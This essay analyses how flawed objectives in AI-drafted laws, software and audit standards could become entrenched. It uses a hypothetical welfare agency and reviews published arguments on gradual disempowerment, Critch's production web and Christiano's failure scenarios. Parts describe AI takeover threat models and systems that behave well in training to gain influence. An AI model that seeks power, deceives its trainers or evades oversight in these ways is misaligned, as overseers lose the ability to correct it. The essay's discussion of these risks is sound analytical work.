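# How flawed AI objectives could become entrenched in laws, code and standards while humans remain in charge

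## What it means for an objective to become entrenched

AI systems, mostly language models, now help people write laws, software, technical standards and organizations' internal procedures. Any rule or program promotes some objective, which may differ slightly from what people wanted. The question is whether such a flaw could become so firmly established in society that nobody removes it, even though no AI seizes power and people keep every legal right to change course.

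A hypothetical welfare agency illustrates how an objective might become entrenched. The agency pays housing and disability support, and the law requires it to pay each person the correct amount. When the minister orders an overhaul, the staff are short of time, so they have a language model draft the detailed eligibility rules, the software caseworkers use to handle claims, and the standard auditors use to judge the agency. All three drafts measure success by how much money the agency recovers from people it overpaid, because the ledger records recovered money but not, for example, a supplement that a widow was owed and never claimed. Lawyers, engineers and auditors read the drafts, find them competent and approve them.

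Suppose that out of every hundred claims, the agency overpays six and underpays six. Staff who aimed at correct payments would look for all twelve errors. Under the new standard, a caseworker raises her office's score by finding an overpayment but not by finding an underpayment, so the office gets good at finding overpayments. When its targets rise, it starts to report debts that do not exist.

Recoveries go up, the minister is pleased, and over the next ten years other people come to rely on the scheme. Courts decide appeals using its definitions of income and household, and their judgments become precedents. Banks accept the agency's electronic income certificates when they grant mortgages. Contractors sell tools that work only with its case format, some in exchange for a share of the money recovered. Towns include the expected recoveries in their budgets and hire teachers on that basis.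 Ministers keep full power to repeal the rules, and parliament could pass the repeal in an afternoon. But by the tenth year, repeal would also mean reopening the judgments, finding the banks another proof of income, buying out the contracts and replacing the towns' lost revenue.

### The basic terms

An *objective* here is what a system, rule or organization actually steers toward, whatever its stated purpose. The agency's stated purpose is correct payment, but since the overhaul its objective has been recovering money. That is a *proxy objective*, something measurable that people or systems pursue in place of what people want. A proxy can work well for years. The amount recovered is a tolerable measure of correct payment as long as overpayment is the main error and nobody tries to raise the figure for its own sake. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists badly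 chosen proxies among the hazards of advanced AI. The concern is that a powerful system could pursue a faulty objective so aggressively that the world drifts away from what humans value. The agency can pursue a faulty objective without such a system, because ordinary caseworkers with ordinary targets do most of the pursuing and the language model needs no goals of its own.

*Entrenchment* is the process by which an arrangement becomes steadily harder to change. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, define it similarly. In its most general sense, they write, the word means that political change has become more difficult than it otherwise would or should be. They distinguish formal entrenchment, which works through legal rules on voting, repeal and amendment, from functional entrenchment, which works through any other means. Social Security, the American public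 pension program, is their example of functional entrenchment. No legal barrier protects it from repeal, but it is very hard to cut because the program led people to organize in its defense. The agency's scheme is functionally entrenched too, since no clause forbids repeal but the banks, contractors and towns all have reasons to oppose it.

Franklin Roosevelt wanted to put Social Security beyond his opponents' reach, and Levinson and Sachs write mainly about politicians who entrench things on purpose, but nobody at the agency planned to entrench anything. In *Democracy's Long Game*, an interview with DiMaggio, the sociologist Paul Starr says that some entrenchment is strategic and some arises from the effects a policy has once it exists. He uses the word neutrally, since the rule of law can be as entrenched as an aristocracy, and he considers entrenched things hard to reverse but not permanent.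 The difficulty of reversing an arrangement is its *reversal cost*, meaning everything that people must spend, rebuild or give up to remove it.

The agency's objective is a result of *path dependence*, meaning that today's options depend on earlier choices, including accidental ones. David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) calls a sequence of economic changes path-dependent when remote events, some of them dominated by chance, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. Had the agency's ledger happened to record underpayments too, the model might have drafted a different audit standard, and the banks and towns would have built on that one. David's later *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* argues that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure, and that path-dependent processes vary in how far they lock in. Evidence that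 accidents shaped the agency's rules therefore doesn't show that the rules are bad or that they will stay.

The term for that claim is *lock-in*, but writers disagree about what it means. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of the environmental risks of AI, treats lock-in as a stricter form of path dependence, in which a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how events of this century could shape the very long run, argues that defining lock-in as the impossibility of change leaves out some of the central cases, in which people in power could change their society but never do. That seems right, and the example of the agency shows why. In the scheme's fortieth year, a minister may be as free to repeal it as each of her predecessors was, and may leave it in place for the same reasons they did. Lock-in is better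 understood as the state in which an arrangement is very likely to last for a very long time, whether or not it could be changed.

Any claim of entrenchment needs a stated length of time, because the word can cover very different spans. The forum post *Here Are The Pathways* defines lock-in as lasting centuries, millennia or longer, though it concedes that its definition is a bit vague. Forethought's essay focuses on effects that would last for a meaningful fraction of the life of civilization. A benefits rule that survives for forty years is entrenched, but by either measure it is not locked in. Even solid evidence about decades is only weak support for a claim about centuries.

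The last pair of terms explains how ministers can keep their powers and still not control the scheme. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, the effective control over decisions. In their account, real authority usually goes to whoever knows more, because a superior who knows little about a proposal does better to approve it than to risk picking something worse. The minister keeps her formal authority over the agency throughout. But after ten years, only the contractor's engineers, working with the language model that maintains the code, can tell which eligibility clause feeds which calculation, so they determine which options reach her and how much each appears to cost.

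### Five conditions

For a fault of this kind to end in lock-in, five things must hold.

1. AI shapes the arrangement.
2. The arrangement serves an objective that departs from what people want.
3. People miss the fault, or do not act on it early.
4. Other things come to depend on the arrangement.
5. Those entitled to change it cannot or do not, for a very long time.

If any of these elements were missing, the case would be different. If a tired official had written the audit standard without help, the result would be a familiar administrative failure, which is bad but no reason to worry about AI in particular. If the standard had rewarded correct payments, its entrenchment would be welcome, as the entrenchment of the rule of law is. If an auditor spots the error in the first spring, a memorandum can fix it. If she spots it only in the tenth year, the fix is still easy provided that no bank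 or town has built on the scheme in the meantime. Schemes become harder to change as more institutions depend on them, which is why *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) describes some courses of action as almost impossible to reverse. And if a government pays the bill and repeals the rules in the thirtieth year, many people will have suffered from false debts, but the flawed objective will not have been locked in for centuries.

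A chain like this can look likely at every link and still be improbable as a whole. As an illustration, with invented figures, let each condition have a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones hold:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The chance that all the conditions hold is about one in six. The 70 percent for the fifth condition is probably far too high if "a very long time" means centuries, and a lower figure would reduce the overall chance. The estimate also covers only one arrangement. A modern state runs thousands, so some could meet every condition even if the chance for each is small. Whether a few such faults would add up to a catastrophe is a separate question.

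Multiplying the figures is valid only because each is the chance of a condition given that the earlier ones hold. If 70 percent were instead the chance of each condition on its own, the product could be far from the chance that all five hold, because the conditions are not independent. That chance could be as high as 70 percent, if the five always occurred together, or as low as zero, if they tended to exclude one another.

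There are grounds for expecting some of the conditions to reinforce each other. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) describes one mechanism with an equation for what a person gains by handing work to AI:

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

Here $P_A$ is the rate at which the delegated work succeeds, $C_A$ is the effort it takes, $n_A$ is the number of people who already delegate, and $r$ is the advantage that each of them adds, for example through shared formats. The success rate falls as $n_A$ grows, because undetected errors spread and people lose the ability to evaluate the results. Each additional user therefore adds $r$ to the appeal of delegating and subtracts a loss of accuracy, scaled by $C_A$. As long as $r$ is larger than that scaled loss, delegating becomes more attractive while the work gets worse. At the agency, heavier use of AI in drafting (the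 first condition) would make faults more likely to slip through (the third), and the common format that banks and contractors depend on (the fourth) would keep everyone drafting in the same way. The size of $r$ in a real agency would have to be measured.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) mathematically models a longer loop, in which institutions shape users, users shape AI systems, and those systems shape institutions. Change slows at each pass, and the slowdown compounds, so the loop may be harder to escape than one person's habit. Caseworkers who have known only the recovery standard may come to see it as the definition of an audit. They would then ask the next language model to follow the same standard, and it would draft the next edition of the rules from documents they wrote. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue more generally that analysts who trace a failure back along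 a single line of causes to a "root cause" miss feedback loops and diffuse contributing factors, which account for much of what happens in complex systems.

Feedback can also work against entrenchment. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes two prominent scenarios of gradual harm from AI because the only feedback in them makes matters worse, as though people would not react to what was happening to them. At the agency, such reactions put the second and third conditions in tension. The further the objective strays from correct payment, the more false debts it produces, and the sooner claimants, journalists and judges notice. A slightly wrong objective is more likely to last, but it does less harm in any one year.

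### Takeover and deliberate rule

Entrenchment resembles two better-known dangers, but arguments about them do not always apply to it. The first is a *takeover*, in which AI systems seize power against human will. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain that some researchers expect AI systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, so a system built to accomplish many goals has a reason to acquire it. Nothing like this happens at the agency. The software would not resist if the minister switched it off, though the towns would. A safety test that searched the drafting model for deception or power-seeking could find nothing, because the fault lies in an audit standard that several humans approved. The agency's case is closer to *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. But an objective can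 become entrenched without people being replaced, since people at the agency may keep their jobs and their votes.

The other related case is deliberate rule by a small group. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a regime might use AI to keep its own values in force for an extremely long time, with automated surveillance and with AI supporters whose loyalty would be far easier to secure than that of human ones. In that case somebody wants the outcome and defends it. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "value lock-in" both for this and for groups stuck in a poor equilibrium that resists attempts to escape it. The agency is an example of the second kind. Removing one ruler would not end its scheme, and everyone involved might privately dislike it. But nobody defends the scheme by jailing auditors who complain or banning parties that promise repeal. An arrangement without a defender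 lasts only because it is hard to reverse, and over centuries that may not be enough.

In practice, the line between accident and policy can blur. A contractor who takes a share of recoveries has a financial reason to lobby for the standard once he understands that it benefits him. If he does, what began as an accident becomes partly deliberate.

Four views of the danger differ over which of the five conditions would hold. The first is that all five can hold in so many institutions at once that the result is a permanent catastrophe. The second, which Jedlička's criticism supports, is that people and institutions would notice the fault and correct it long before then. The third is that faults may well persist for decades, but nothing lasts for centuries unless an enforcer actively keeps it in place. The fourth is that permanence matters little, because faulty objectives already govern people's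 lives and the important dispute is the political one over who sets them and who profits.

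## The case that this route can end in permanent catastrophe

A welfare agency that invents debts is a scandal, but a country can recover from it. The catastrophe at issue is of another order. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, defines existential risks as potential outcomes that would end in human extinction or in an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Several researchers argue that society could reach such an outcome without any AI system planning it, if many institutions went wrong in the same direction until nobody was able to put them right. Their arguments fit together like this:

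1. AI improves the pursuit of easily measured goals faster than the pursuit of goals that are hard to measure.
2. Competition pushes companies, agencies and states to hand decisions to AI systems that pursue such measures, and those that hold back lose ground.
3. When systems pursue the measures hard enough, the measures come apart from what people want.
4. People who try to correct this depend on evidence and advice that the same systems produce, so correction weakens.
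5. As AI replaces human work, institutions stop needing people, and people lose the leverage that this need gave them.
6. Trouble in the economy, the state and culture spreads from each to the others, so none of them stays healthy enough to repair the rest.

Conclusion: humanity could permanently lose the ability to steer its own future, even if nobody intended this and people kept their formal rights.

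### Goals that are easy to measure

The premises about measurement and correction come from the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano lists other pairs of this kind, such as reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's effective control over resources. It is already easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and he expects machine learning to widen the gap because it can test a huge number of strategies.

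Better pursuit of a proxy often delivers more of the real goal too, up to a point, so a wider gap is not necessarily harmful. The benefits agency overpays six claims in every hundred, so software that raised recoveries from three claims per hundred to six could do so by finding real errors. If the target then rose to eight, even perfect software could meet it only by adding at least two false debts. Christiano forecasts that many institutions will go past that point. He expects companies to end up making their profits mostly by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft, and police forces to suppress complaints and hide their own failures. He also expects new laws to seem to solve problems because voters have become worse at perceiving them.

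People will be able to fight back for a while by improving the proxies and restricting particular abuses. But as the system grows more complex, he argues, finding the right fix becomes too hard for human reasoning and needs its own trial and error, which again requires a measurable target. If the agency's overseers respond to the false debts by ordering it to reduce appeals, for example, software that tests thousands of versions of the demand letter may find the one that deters the most people from appealing. The appeal rate, which would otherwise have exposed the fault, would then fall and hide it.

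Christiano suggests that people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Many would sense it, but people really would be getting richer for a while, and a state that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He cites no data for this forecast, and he doesn't present it as the probable outcome. In the comments under the essay, he said his median outcome was that people would solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe.

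The same comments also give reasons to doubt that this outcome would be permanent. Christiano agreed there that the first part of his essay was misleading in one respect, because he expected a takeover by AI systems to follow soon afterward, perhaps within about a year. The essay's second part describes such a takeover, by systems that behave well in training because good behavior wins them influence. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that the intermediate stage is unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo problems such as click-maximizing feeds, while people who had lost the power to undo them would go on to lose nearly all control. If either is right, a society that runs on bad proxies under nominal human control would be temporary, and an argument for lock-in without takeover has to give a further reason why it would last.

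Christiano gave part of such an argument in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He said that once people have built a collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no other options, and the system could clearly stop them from rolling it back. Having no other options would make the system extremely hard to reverse even without hostile AI, while a system that could stop people is much closer to takeover. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely risk scenarios look like a world in which very few humans understand the most important domains. That would be the agency's problem, in which only a few engineers can trace what the rules do, on the scale of a civilization.

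### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) tells a story meant to show why it would not help if a company saw the damage and refused to automate further. Technology companies start selling assistants that study a firm's cash flow and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find they can automate nearly all their own work, and firms that don't use the software fall behind. Eventually, mostly automated firms in materials, construction and manufacturing form a "production web" that can run without any input from firms outside it.

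Each firm in the web is loosely trying to maximize production in its industry, but its true objective is encoded in a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned years earlier, when the software was new. The firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow for them, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Consumers have plenty of cheap goods, so the firms are hard to challenge under antitrust law, which is based on consumer welfare. By the time people are certain that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the firms' facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. The firms gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans die out.

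Critch then retells the story with different steps. In one version, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose significance. Governments that consider shutting the production web down find no way to do it without a civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them. Every version ends the same way. Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to play out whoever carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so aligning or closing one firm would not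 change the outcome.

Scott Alexander's earlier essay *Ascended Economy?* (2016) makes the same point with a battery company that replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. Each replacement makes sense for profit, but each also weakens the connection between the company and the things people want batteries for.

Critch wrote every version of the story, and competition wins in all of them, so their agreement is not evidence that the real world would behave this way. He also assumes the flawed objective. If the parameters reflected what the firms' owners wanted, the owners could direct the web's output toward human needs however automated it became. The ending, with its well-defended factories, is also hard to distinguish from a takeover that nobody plotted. The story does support the narrower point that fixing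 organizations one at a time may fail when their rivals punish them for being fixed. Critch adds that protective processes can be robust too, such as market-like competition to supply good regulation.

He remarks that building a tightly coupled system, in which a change in one part quickly forces changes in others, may itself be a process of this kind, because tight couplings often require more tight couplings to patch their problems. This applies directly to laws and code. If an agency linked its software to the banks' systems to fix a delay, and then to the tax office's to fix errors from the first link, each repair would make the agency harder to reform.

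### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large social systems, such as economies and governments, currently satisfy human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them and partly because they rely on human labor and thought. The paper claims that both kinds of influence will weaken if these systems come to rely on people less. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Failures in one system can also aggravate failures in others. It concludes that if enough systems fail together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and might even be unable to feed themselves.

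The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people partly because they rely on them. People use explicit controls, such as voting, striking and boycotting, when they want to change something. This reliance produces implicit alignment, which works without anyone intending it. Companies make what households want because households earn wages and spend them. A state that needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order. If AI did all this work, citizens might still vote, but the state would have less to lose by ignoring them.

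Kulveit and colleagues support this with some data. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and labor's share has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Those figures show that the economy depends on people today, but not whether AI will end that dependence or what would follow. Kulveit and colleagues also cite rentier states, which live on oil revenue more than on taxes, as states that grew more independent of their citizens when they needed less of their money. These cases are closer to a test, but a rentier state still needs human soldiers and officials, so they test only the loss of dependence on citizens' money. Kulveit and colleagues concede that implicit alignment is hard to recognize because nobody has ever seen its absence. For the same reason, nobody has measured how much protection it gives.

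Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state resembles the story of the benefits agency. Politicians would ostensibly make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. Oversight boards would still exist, but they might need more AI to review an AI system's decisions. In the extreme case, AI systems would draft and interpret law in forms suited to machines, and citizens could not follow the rules they lived under without AI's help. Society can drift away from human interests even when each system exactly meets its local specification. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems already draft contracts and analyze legal documents, but they present a large role for AI in legislation and judging only as conceivable.

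Healthy institutions can restrain failing ones, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains states, but the paper argues that such influence can just as easily do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Repairs can also move a problem instead of solving it. If AI takes most jobs and the state taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on the state's payments while the state no longer depends on their taxes. The economic problem becomes a political one, because the state gains leverage over the people who were supposed to control it. A state that protected its citizens from harmful AI-made media would likewise gain power over what they see and hear.

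The paper's most concrete case is a small one. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and occasionally hostile persona that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, would easily fall into Sydney-like behavior after a few lines of prompting. The paper describes the harm as slight and treats Sydney as an early example of a cultural pattern that survives because machines reproduce it easily. The case shows that an accident no developer wanted can outlast the product it came from. But the paper also reports that companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent the behavior, so in this case people noticed the pattern and largely contained it.

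Kulveit and colleagues quote a probability from a 2024 post by Critch but give none of their own. Critch believed there was an additional 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to advanced AI in a way that led to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. The figure is his personal judgment and does not follow from the evidence on rentier states and labor statistics.

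### Collapse instead of permanence

The arguments so far assume that bad arrangements last. Kasirzadeh describes how they could end in permanent catastrophe even if they don't last very long. She contrasts two hypotheses. In the "decisive" one, an abrupt event such as an attack by a superintelligent system ruins humanity. In the "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions include manipulation, misinformation, surveillance and insecure systems, which most writers class as social or ethical risks and treat separately from existential ones.

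On this hypothesis, a flawed benefits system would need to last only decades, not centuries, to contribute to a permanent catastrophe, as long as it was one of many weaknesses in place when a war or financial crisis arrived. The argument instead requires evidence that such faults could leave society so fragile that a modest shock would destroy it, and that nobody could rebuild afterward. Kasirzadeh cites a large literature on the individual harms but leaves it to other work to estimate the critical thresholds beyond which they would endanger civilization. Without those estimates, nobody can say how close a society with many such faults would be to collapse.

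Faults would be more dangerous in combination if they were alike, and Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains why AI could make them alike. When many AI agents share the same weaknesses, one unusual case can mislead all of them at once, and a human overseer sees several confident systems that agree. If the agency's auditors checked its recovery standard with the same language model that drafted it, the model's approval would look like an independent second opinion. Different human drafters would be less likely to make the same mistake in every ministry.

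### Which conditions the authors argue for

| Condition | Christiano | Critch | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shapes the arrangement | Assumes that AI is in broad use | Argues from competition | Argue from competition, cost and governments' wish for control |
| It serves a flawed objective | Argues from what is easy to measure | Assumes it | Argue from existing bad incentives and the shrinking need for people |
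| People miss the fault or do not act early | Argues that correction itself runs on proxies | Tells a story in which cheap goods and lost records hide the fault | Argue that prosperity masks the change and that repairs shift the burden |
| Other things come to depend on it | Mostly assumes it | Tells a story of dependence and suggests that tight coupling breeds more | Argue from network effects and reliance on state payments |
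| Nobody changes it for a very long time | Expects takeover to follow | Ends the story in extinction | Argue that people lose their leverage, with no estimate of duration |

The last condition has the least support. Two papers from 2026, *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use models of feedback to make the earlier steps more precise, but equations alone cannot show that such feedback would last for centuries.

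### Whether people must become redundant

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. The benefits agency case does not. The narrower claim about laws and code therefore requires less progress in AI, and to that extent it is easier to believe.

But the larger argument also depends heavily on redundancy, which explains why people who hated an arrangement would be unable to end it. While the agency still needs its caseworkers, they can strike or refuse to send out false demands, and taxpayers can withhold cooperation. The fault would then persist only because of the difficulty of reversing it, and the people opposing it would still have leverage. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even the most abhorrent systems of the past depended on people, and that this dependence eventually caused them to collapse if they failed to meet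 basic human needs. On that account, even the worst of these arrangements would not be permanent as long as institutions still needed people.

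## The case that people and institutions would notice and correct the fault

At the benefits agency, the minister can't tell which clause feeds which calculation, and a claimant with a false debt doesn't know that thousands of other people received the same letter. Much of the pessimism assumes that this ignorance would last. Critics doubt that it would, arguing that people would have capable AI systems of their own to advise them, institutions would have time to learn, and those harmed would fight back.

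### AI advisers that serve the people they advise

Much of this debate took place online after Kulveit and colleagues published their paper on gradual disempowerment in January 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted the paper's conclusion, provided that developers learn to make an AI system do what its user wants at little extra cost. He expected that people would then ask such systems where a proposed way of running a company or a government would lead, and choose something else if the answer was that everyone would lose power. He thought this required neither public spirit nor much coordination, because shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their own power and so each have a selfish reason to ask. He found it hard to believe that very powerful people would ask for no advice until their own organizations had already deluded them.

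*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, applies the argument to the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier, and truthful AI assistants could warn them that their current course leads to disaster. On this view, ordinary citizens might still lose most of their influence while these few kept theirs. The notes give a rough personal estimate, made after a couple of days with the paper, that the disempowerment of everyone despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

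The same notes quote the paper's passage on politicians who rely on AI to write and interpret the law, with the reply that this seems good if the AI is well aligned. An aligned drafting system might have told the agency's lawyers that a standard based on recoveries ignores the widow's unclaimed supplement. But that depends on whom the system is aligned with, since the staff wanted a standard they could measure from the ledger and the model gave them one. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, imagines a similar problem on a larger scale, in which a government deploys a very capable AI while factions argue over whether it should prioritize world peace or domestic interests. The result is a muddled mix of directives, which the factions then compete to edit.

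Duvenaud called Greenblatt's objection obvious and said the paper had not directly addressed it. He replied that AI systems that each represent one person, even if fully aligned, won't necessarily solve collective action problems, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. If several small states in an arms race each had an excellent AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to it. But they might also race to make binding threats, or refuse a complicated deal because they feared losing power under it later. Duvenaud said he wasn't certain, and that the open empirical question is whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

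He also compared people to monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some humans advocate loyally for the monkeys, but they can't earn as much as humans who work only for themselves, and eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell the forest. The analogy omits an important difference, which is that people would start out with both the capital and the formal authority, while the monkeys never owned the city or wrote its laws. The critics argue largely that people would use that capital and authority.

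A participant who sided with the paper described a contest between two teams of people and AI. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B gives the same instruction, on condition that its people stay in charge. The participant predicted that if only the more powerful team survives, it will be A, and A's people will no longer be in charge. Greenblatt replied that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power in the same way as A's and still let people decide how to use it, so the condition puts B at almost no disadvantage. If alignment is not solved, B has to spend time solving it, but he expected a single delay of perhaps a month, while the participant seemed to expect a permanent handicap. Neither had data on the size of B's disadvantage, and the result of the contest depends on it.

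At the agency, the corresponding obstacle is the effort of organizing a campaign. Suppose that false debts cost 50,000 claimants $100 a year each, while the scheme earns three contractors $1 million a year each. Claimants lose $5 million and contractors gain $3 million, so abolishing the scheme would leave the two groups better off overall. But each claimant has only $100 a year at stake, and an honest adviser might tell her that a campaign isn't worth a day of her time. If her adviser could find the other 49,999 claimants and join them in a single lawsuit within minutes, a campaign would be worth her while. The contractors' advisers would be just as loyal, and they would correctly report that abolishing the scheme would cost each of their clients $1 million a year.

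The claimants might also have weaker advisers than the contractors. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, an essay by one of the paper's authors, points out that companies and states will get AI representatives too, and that whoever pays for more computing will get better ones. Someone who sues a large company today may face a better legal team but can sometimes outsmart it, because both sides think with human brains. A cheap model is less likely to outsmart a very expensive one. A company's AI systems can also share information and plans freely, while the systems representing a million citizens serve people with different goals.

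Such an advantage would matter more in some disputes than in others. If the agency demanded $600 from someone who owed nothing, a cheap model could probably prove the error from her payslips, and a better model on the agency's side would have little basis for a rebuttal. Lobbying over the audit standard is different because money and coordination matter there. The essay's author admits that it is unclear how differences in cognitive power affect bargaining. The author's research group tried to study this by having AI systems negotiate with one another, but cut nearly all of the work for lack of funding.

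The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. According to the essay, these delegates would help at the margin but would not be enough, and people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens. The two sides still disagree widely about how likely a bad outcome is. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud estimated a 70 to 80 percent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though that estimate does not cover flawed laws and code alone.

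Good advice also won't help if people don't want it. As part of its best case for the other side, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which people increasingly prefer AI that plays down future risks. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but most customers take the systems' warnings as an attack and ignore them. Duvenaud expects people to keep relying on AI even when they know it is biased, much as they rely on Wikipedia, because almost nobody will have a more trustworthy source.

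### Slow adoption

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can study a gradual problem as it develops and respond better than they could in advance, whereas a coup may leave no time to respond. This argument doesn't depend on advisers being loyal. How much time people would have depends on how fast AI spreads.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect it to take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, describes the steps they expect each advance to go through. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organizations and governments adapt their procedures, structures, laws and norms. Feedback from real use shapes research along the way. In his slides on the essay,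 Narayanan stresses that there is a big gap between models and products, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. Better models alone may therefore not speed up the later steps much. On this account, the agency would try its new standard in a few offices first, somebody would notice that caseworkers had stopped looking for underpayments, and the agency would correct the problem with a memorandum.

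Adoption has been fast since then. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American households and the telephone about six, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, though newer technologies have tended to spread faster. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the use of generative AI at nearly 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. These figures aren't directly comparable, since wiring a house takes far more work than opening a website. Most users also don't use the tools every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports 62 percent adoption in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users were daily users, which would be about 16 percent of all respondents. According to the Stanford HAI report's chapter on the economy, 88 percent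 of surveyed organizations use AI in some form, but the use of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, is still at an early stage.

The early steps have been quick, but organizations still seem far from rebuilding themselves around AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim stands. The dispute over whether AI is normal was still active in May, when Thompson (2026) returned to it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. Narayanan and Kapoor's companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns against judging the thesis by one release. They found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people, and by the same reasoning, one impressive model wouldn't refute them.

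Slow change in organizations slows gradual disempowerment, because AI can't replace people in an institution that hasn't reorganized to do without them. It offers less protection against flaws in laws and code. An official can draft a rule with a language model on the day she first opens it, while her ministry may need years to work out how to review such drafts. The Stanford HAI report describes a field that is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt." When individuals adopt AI faster than institutions adapt, faulty drafts could get through before anyone has built the safeguards.

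The last of the four steps is also hard to tell apart from entrenchment. The courts and banks that came to rely on the agency's scheme were adapting to it, and in doing so they made it costlier to remove. What matters is whether people find the fault first. Suppose, with invented figures, that in any year there is a 20 percent chance that somebody finds and fixes the fault, and that a fix becomes too expensive after ten years. The chance that the fault survives that long is

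0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

If other institutions adapt so fast that the fix becomes too expensive after three years, the chance is

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

If AI also made faults easier to find and repair, raising the yearly chance of a fix to 50 percent, the chance that the fault would remain after three years would fall to about 13 percent. Fast adoption is therefore dangerous mainly where detection doesn't speed up too. The calculation assumes that the chance of a fix is the same every year, but at the agency it would probably shrink as more banks and towns came to rely on the scheme.

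Ordinary technologies can also become entrenched before people understand their harms. Jedlička gives the example of fossil fuels and combustion engines, whose effect on the climate became clear only after societies depended on them. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues against Narayanan and Kapoor on different grounds, saying that people can't control AI without technical breakthroughs. The agency's scheme could go wrong whichever side is right, because people approved the faulty rule themselves.

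### Public resistance

In August 2026, Jedlička criticized the gradual scenarios in Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues for leaving out people's reactions. He lists several social mechanisms that could disturb the process they describe.

People respond to how they interpret a situation, as when a rumor causes a run that ruins a sound bank. Their beliefs can lead to organized action. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have used strikes and bargaining to demand rules on AI. Jedlička expects more such action, partly because AI threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize. He also cites reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened, which could turn people against AI systems that supervise them too closely. Countries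 differ in their laws and institutions, so he expects AI to develop along several paths at different speeds.

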